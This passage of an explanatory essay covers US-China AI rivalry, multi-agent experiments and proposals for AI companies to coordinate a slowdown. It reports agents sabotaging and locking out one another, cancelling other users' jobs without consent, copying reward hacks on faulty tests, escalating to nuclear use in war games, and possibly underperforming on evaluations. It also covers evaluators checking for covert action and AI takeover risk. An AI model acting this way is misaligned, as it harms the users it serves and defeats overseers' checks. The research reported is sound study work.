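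The two governments therefore disagree about both the facts and what counts as wrongdoing. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. The United States objects to distilling someone else's model at scale and without permission. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports Anthropic's claim that such operations can involve fake accounts and stolen payment cards. But the advisory accuses the companies of violating terms of use, which are set by a company and not agreed between governments. If one side considers normal what the other considers cheating, retaliation can begin even though neither believes it broke a rule.

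Outsiders cannot easily check the accusations, because the companies that made them hold most of the account records. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says such beliefs increasingly shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Despite the dispute, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York less than two weeks after the advisory and announced a continuing dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University as saying that a system for reporting AI incidents would not require the two sides to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expected companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage regardless.

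Rivals have always copied valuable technology, and theft of chip or jet engine designs would strain relations as much as theft of AI does. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, differs because an ordinary customer can do it. A company that sells access to its model is also selling the outputs that others can use to copy part of it, and it cannot block every copier without turning away legitimate customers.

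Copying can also make war less likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind the United States and use American discoveries. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy the work China hoped to learn from. In the two-period example, if copying kept A's chance of winning next period at 50% instead of 20%, waiting would be better than fighting. The United States has good commercial reasons to stop distillation and espionage, but if it succeeded, China would fall further behind and know less about the size of the gap.

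## How do AI agents behave when they act for rivals?

If governments and companies let AI agents deal with their rivals for them, whether an agreement holds would depend partly on how the agents behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination means the agents have compatible aims but still get in each other's way, like two drivers who swerve to the same side. Conflict means their aims differ and they end up worse off than if they had made a deal. Collusion means they cooperate at somebody else's expense, as pricing software at German petrol stations appears to have done.

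The survey also lists seven conditions that raise the risk. Some agents know more than others, and some cannot make commitments that others trust. A change in one agent can spread through a network, feedback between agents can escalate out of control, and a group can develop aims or abilities that no member had. Competition can favour ruthless agents, and agents can attack one another's security.

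### Sharing a limited resource

Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one boat takes 20 while the others take 10, it catches more that month, but the stock recovers only to 80. If all five take 20, no fish are left.

In GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five copies of one language model drew on a shared stock in three scenarios. The most successful model kept the stock going less than 54% of the time, and communication between the agents proved essential. The agents may also have failed to foresee the results of their choices, so one version, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Those models are long out of date, and the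 agents were not acting for users.

For *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen built 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for the same resource. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In another, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best possible outcome.

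| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all the jobs | 64% | 30% | Better than the single agent with four or eight users, once a team leader ranks jobs by value |
| Time to merge code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a leader and an agreed order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar and urgent patients | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with stricter booking rules for every agent |

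A fourth setting involved group meals and bookings in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, that user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the ordering agent had the message in view when it placed the order only 47–67% of the time.

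Larger teams did worse on the computing budget, partly because most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built by OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The group usually finished more valuable work when this happened, but a government would hardly accept a rival's agent cancelling its projects to raise the group's total.

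These users were not enemies, and their requests left room for compromise, so agents acting for rivals would probably do worse. The best remedies in the table also depend on a leader or a rule that every agent follows, and rival states would first have to agree on one.

Another problem is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. With the Sol model, they completed 6 on average. Giving every agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Different numbers had no effect on the Haiku model's agents, which all kept choosing the same option.

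In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies of one model all defected at the same moment. If two rivals license the same model, their agents might stop cooperating at the same time.

### Orders that conflict

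The experiment closest to real rivalry gave each agent orders that conflicted with the others'. Anthropic set three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the more recent Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

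Greater ability had mixed effects on how peaceful the agents were. Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and a more capable agent can use force sooner. In many of the truces, the agents explained their conflicting orders to each other, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. That works when the agents share an employer, but agents of two rival governments would each report to somebody who had given the conflicting order deliberately.

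### Attack or hold back

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they chose each round to attack or do nothing. One attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, 320 games in all, and every player in a game ran on the same model.

| Rules | Games that ended in war, all models | Games that ended in war, Claude Sonnet |
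|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0% |
| Three agents | 81% | 30% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten rounds | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% | 0% |

Messages helped even though promises were not binding, since agents could use them to establish that they expected peace. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars between two agents began in the first round, so bad experiences during the game cannot explain those 51. When agents knew which round would be the last, cooperation collapsed entirely, as the theory of repeated games predicts, and three-quarters of the wars in those games also began in the first round. Treaties with a fixed expiry date could put such agents in a similar position.

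How often games ended in war varied widely by model. Across all four sets of rules, OpenAI's GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of games, Google's Gemini in 85%, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in 32.5%. If these differences are stable, a government could use the maker's name to predict how its rival's agent would behave.

Experiments suggest that which maker's models cooperate most depends on the game. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, cites a 2025 study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that study, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this badly hurt their scores, while Gemini exploited cooperators and Claude adapted to its opponents. In Payne's own simulated crises, Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. The experiments used different model versions and rules, so their results don't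 contradict each other.

### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known test of language models in international crises. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries, which chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, on each of 14 days. Simulations began either at peace, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Many countries built up their arms, and a few used nuclear weapons.

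In *AI Arms and Influence*, three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 18 of the games, the two models came from different makers. Each turn, both leaders announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, a model had chosen a smaller nuclear campaign or a final nuclear warning, and a random accident built into the game turned that choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

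In these games, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake. In the middle range, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An agent that behaved this way would pass the low-stakes trials that advocates of AI diplomacy recommend, but could not be trusted when much was at stake.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much calmer results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the team varied by country and wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although some recommended threatening to use them in about a fifth.

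Part of the gap comes from counting whole games rather than single turns. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used nuclear weapons 2% of the time, independently on each turn, would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. But GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments and in a third, in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), and its behaviour changed far more than this difference in counting can explain.

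| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action in a crisis, with no live opponent | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a country against another model for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
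| Touchent, in English | Choose the final move against a country that cannot retaliate, after an instruction to win | Every run |

Touchent's scenario made launching the surest way to win, and its prompt never mentioned civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs even when its side was already winning comfortably. The scenario therefore tests whether a model holds back without being told to, which is a narrower question than how it would advise a real government.

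Neither the calmer nor the more violent results include people facing the same choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four training exercises, on topics such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16–33% of second-round ones. Every model's actions became more severe between rounds, and so did the students'. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a supervisor who read only the explanations could miss the escalation. The students were not officials, and a choice that matches theirs is not necessarily right.

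### Cheating that spreads

An agent may also learn bad conduct from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

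Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code visible, 34% of agents still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that the record also gives them a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but most agents ignored a single warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, every agent in those networks followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but new agents that took over with only written notes were hardly more likely to cheat.

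All these agents were teammates. Between rivals, some copying of violations is useful, because strategies such as tit for tat deter cheating by answering one violation with another. But agents might also copy violations that did them no harm, simply because those violations went unpunished. If an inspectorate published how a state had evaded its checks, other states' agents might learn the method. Using a fresh agent for each task could limit the damage.

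Models also differed here, and their ranking was not consistent across studies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### From games to governments

A government using such agents would write their instructions, and in one study small changes in wording had large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's war game with one small model, Mistral 7B, running it ten times for each change. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57% and ended nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep such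 models out of national security work are premature.

Wording can also make agents more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by eight percentage points. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two governments could give the same model what they thought was the same task and get agents that behave very differently.

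A model suffers no consequences when it loses a simulated war. Payne suggests that people may have avoided using nuclear weapons partly out of fear, which models do not share, though it is also possible that no real crisis has put enough pressure on leaders to use them. Touchent presented the decision to models as a move in an academic game because several of them refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Results from games may therefore exaggerate what those models would do if they believed the situation was real. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions had real consequences, and the agents still escalated, but those models are from 2023.

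None of these crisis experiments included a person who could block an agent's choices, and such a person would presumably stop many of the worst ones. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may approve an agent's advice with little thought. An official who asks only once may also get an unusual answer. When Jensen's team asked the same crisis question five times, the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and something milder in others. Asking several times would be an easy way to reveal such differences.

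Developers could train agents to cooperate, but the agents' owners may want to win. None of these experiments tested this case. The nearest evidence is GPT-5.2's record in *AI Arms and Influence*. Without a deadline it held back, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost all four of its games against other makers' models. With a deadline it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If so, the prospect of defeat could override that training, but not completely, since GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war.

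An owner who saw those results could add a deadline, rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) builds this kind of selection into a game. Each agent starts with 10 units, and whatever one agent gives away is doubled for the recipient. If A and B each give the other 5, both finish with 15. If A gives 5 and B gives nothing, B finishes with 20 and A with 5. The richer half of the agents survives into the next generation, so generosity can easily die out. Donors see information about the recipient's reputation, so they can refuse to help agents that never give.

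An agent with a competitive owner is therefore more likely to keep cooperating if its cooperation depends on what the rival does. Some models already tend to favor conditional cooperation. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" in a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

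An agent that cooperates conditionally must judge whether its rival is keeping the conditions, and agents can be easy to fool. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic did not warn the agent that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of its Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A government with a weaker model would take a bigger risk by cooperating on the same terms.

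## Can competing AI companies agree to slow down?

The companies that build AI agents face the same pressure to win as the people who use those agents. A company that slows down alone loses customers and recruits to its rivals. In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down anyway, but it still needed an arrangement that companies would stick to.

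A company can publish a pledge whose terms depend on what its rivals do. Several companies can adopt a shared standard, or let outsiders check whether each is keeping its commitments. A government can also pass a law, so that the companies no longer need to rely on one another's promises. Most proposals made in 2026 combined two or more of these.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such policies usually give the developer some leeway if rivals do less.

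The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says only that whether the company adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

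Anthropic's policy once let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

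These clauses are reasonable for each company individually, because stopping alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival, but together they are weak. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, every company starts at 9, and one drops to 3. A company with a rule like OpenAI's could then go down to just above 3, as long as it judged that the total risk would hardly change. One careless developer could therefore lower everyone else's standards. The clauses also depend on knowing what safeguards a rival really has, and a company under commercial pressure may be quick to assume they are weak.

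### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a firmer arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It would work as follows:

1. Developers, or outsiders acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The developer notifies the others, which pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
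5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step separates this from an ordinary safety policy. A company that discovers a danger normally falls behind its rivals if it stops, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If its rivals stop too, it has much less to lose from an honest test, though still something, because a pause hurts a company about to release a model more than one that has just released its own.

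Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to enforce it. They could sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor, which would tell every company to pause when any one model failed. The law could also require a pause. Of the versions that don't rely on government, those that bind companies most tightly are the most likely to break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett treat as a serious obstacle.

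### Would antitrust law allow it?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or cut output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that violates Section 1 can owe its victims three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the worst violations.

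An agreement to pause looks anticompetitive because competitors would be delaying better products, which competition is supposed to deliver. The most awkward precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court decision. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who said that racing was unsafe would be making much the same argument.

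Officials have also brought cases against companies over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

Those carmakers, however, were holding back a safety improvement, whereas companies that paused AI development would be holding back the source of the danger. A defender of the pause could say that it would set no prices, leave existing products on sale and last only until the precautions were ready. Courts have long tolerated joint safety standards if the process for setting them is fair. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies sharing information about cyber threats were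 unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which suggests that the notification in Alaga and Schuett's third step carries less antitrust risk than the joint pause that follows it.

If the rivals hired a common auditor, they would not have to talk to one another, but courts have sometimes treated parallel deals through one go-between as a single conspiracy. A legal requirement avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a regulator is not making an agreement with its competitors. Companies can lobby for such a law together, since American law protects joint petitions to the government.

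Congress could pass an antitrust waiver, and the Defense Production Act is a partial model. The Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. In 2023 Anthropic made a more modest request, asking regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination existing law permits.

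The companies' leaders seem well aware of the risk. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that any slowdown must avoid feeling like regulatory capture or "collusion among the frontier labs", according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

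### From the July letter to the September plan

Anthropic had already asked for binding law in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

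The government had already done something like this. Earlier in the year, ARY News reports, it cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, so people who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down could still sign.

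The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories, who disagreed in the comments they attached to the letter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for establishing common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

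Schulman's point matters most if the race is an assurance game, because the signatures of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and of several Anthropic founders are some evidence that each company would hold back if the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that rivals are worried would change little.

Amodei followed with an essay on 12 September, giving two reasons for having changed position. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

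The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any later promise, and compared it to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company also gives up less by taking this step alone than by taking either of the other two alone, since being watched does not by itself slow its work.

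Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). But Outlook India reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. An agreement only to withhold releases would be much weaker, because a company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones, which is the process that worried Amodei most.

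### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new name for all AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company, which news reports variously call xAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
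- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or standard testing method. Heads of other companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

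None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could comply fully and still speed up. The accord is more useful as groundwork for a later limit, because a company with monitors, auditors and a responsible board committee would find it easier to show that it was keeping to one. On 3 December the White House set deadlines, and the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, though their lawyers will presumably want them to avoid discussing release dates.

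### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
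- Evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A powerful new model waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to develop a more advanced successor.
- Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Only the last two would directly slow companies down. Suppose a company would otherwise take four months to build each new model with the help of the previous one. A 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle to at most seven months, and to less if older models could do much of the work in the meantime.

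Amodei also said that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Both positions make the proposal more burdensome for Anthropic than it had to be. They also count against the suspicion that the company wanted a weak federal law to replace strict state laws.

To improve security and alignment, Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. But according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic had released new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, and OpenAI had also kept releasing frontier models.

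The delay is better evidence of sincerity than a pledge, because Anthropic gave something up without a promise from anyone else. But six weeks is short, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway. Embedded evaluators could in principle find out, if the company let them see its plans.

### What evaluators have been allowed to see

The companies were at first less open than their announcements suggested. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, cited people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators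 had progressed. Anthropic said the article did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators have less access under a three-tier system. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

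| Evaluator | Company | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
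| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. If an employee tells Apollo's team something, they cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can say that it declined. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning.

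Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Another assessor, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should own no shares in the company it examines, but an evaluator that the company might buy has a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose the evaluators in their own programmes, so an evaluator that expects to be replaced may soften its conclusions.

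METR now works with both companies, which makes it a little like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. It could tell each company that the other was keeping a promise without revealing how. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and banning evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, it would protect trade secrets but make a shared auditor impossible.

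So far, evaluators mostly judge whether models are safe. An agreement to slow down would also require someone to check how much compute a company uses to build better models, and Anthropic lists compute among the information too sensitive to publish.

### Ways to enforce a slower pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out how the US government could enforce a slowdown with auditors inside the companies. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute running existing models for customers. It proposes three longer-lasting rules:

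| Rule | What auditors must check | How a company could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety work | That the customers are real, that the company trains on nothing they produce, and that it publishes the safety work | A friendly "customer" generates training data and sells it back |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What the company's models are doing all day, and whether it counts as AI research | Staff describe research as testing or safety work, or keep updating an "old" model |
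| Each company stays below a maximum risk, such as 1% a month | The company's plans, safeguards and models, in enough depth to estimate the risk | The company presses assessors for low estimates, or writes reassuring documents that it does not follow |

Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable. The 25% rule addresses this by requiring publication, because a company that passed off capability research as safety work would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may avoid using its best methods in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5%, with exceptions that auditors approve.

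Under the compute rule a company would have 5% of its compute left for improving its models. The AI Futures Project assumes that spillovers from safety work would be worth another 5%. The cut is severe, but large companies have a lot of compute. At the rate used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 chips 100 days. A company with a million such chips could do it with its 5% in 58 days, if it ran no other experiments. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than such a run, which suggests that the rule would slow a rich company without stopping it. The AI Futures Project proposes that officials track the models' abilities and adjust the percentages.

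Companies could make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by briefly training the models on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it trained them to underperform.

The nine-month lag affects fast progress most. If models became twice as useful for research every nine months, a company would lose half of that help because of the lag. If their usefulness doubled every three months, it would lose seven-eighths. Sceptics who expect slow progress therefore have little reason to oppose the rule. The rule would also delay when a model became capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's aims.

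A limit on risk targets the danger directly, and would reward a company for choosing a less efficient but safer design. In the AI Futures Project's example, assessors think that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while preserving the lead over China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months would together create a risk of about 40%. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

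Nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover the way engineers measure metal fatigue, so this rule depends most on the assessors' judgment. That makes it the easiest to bend, either by a company under scrutiny or by an official who wants to punish one. A rule about percentages of compute is cruder, but violations are easier to prove.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal for audited risk reports, saying they are useful only when a company respects the spirit of the exercise. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

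The AI Futures Project thinks that agreements between companies might be enough for some of these rules. If all the companies trusted the same risk assessments, each could reduce its risk a little and wait for the others to follow, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The project calls this very fragile, since one defector could restart the race. Even a well-enforced American slowdown could last only a limited time, because the project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped entirely.

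### The case against

Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race. Limiting every company to the same percentage of its compute would tend to preserve the existing order. If each may use only 5% to build better models, the company with the most compute can still use the most for research, and a challenger can't catch up by devoting a larger share.

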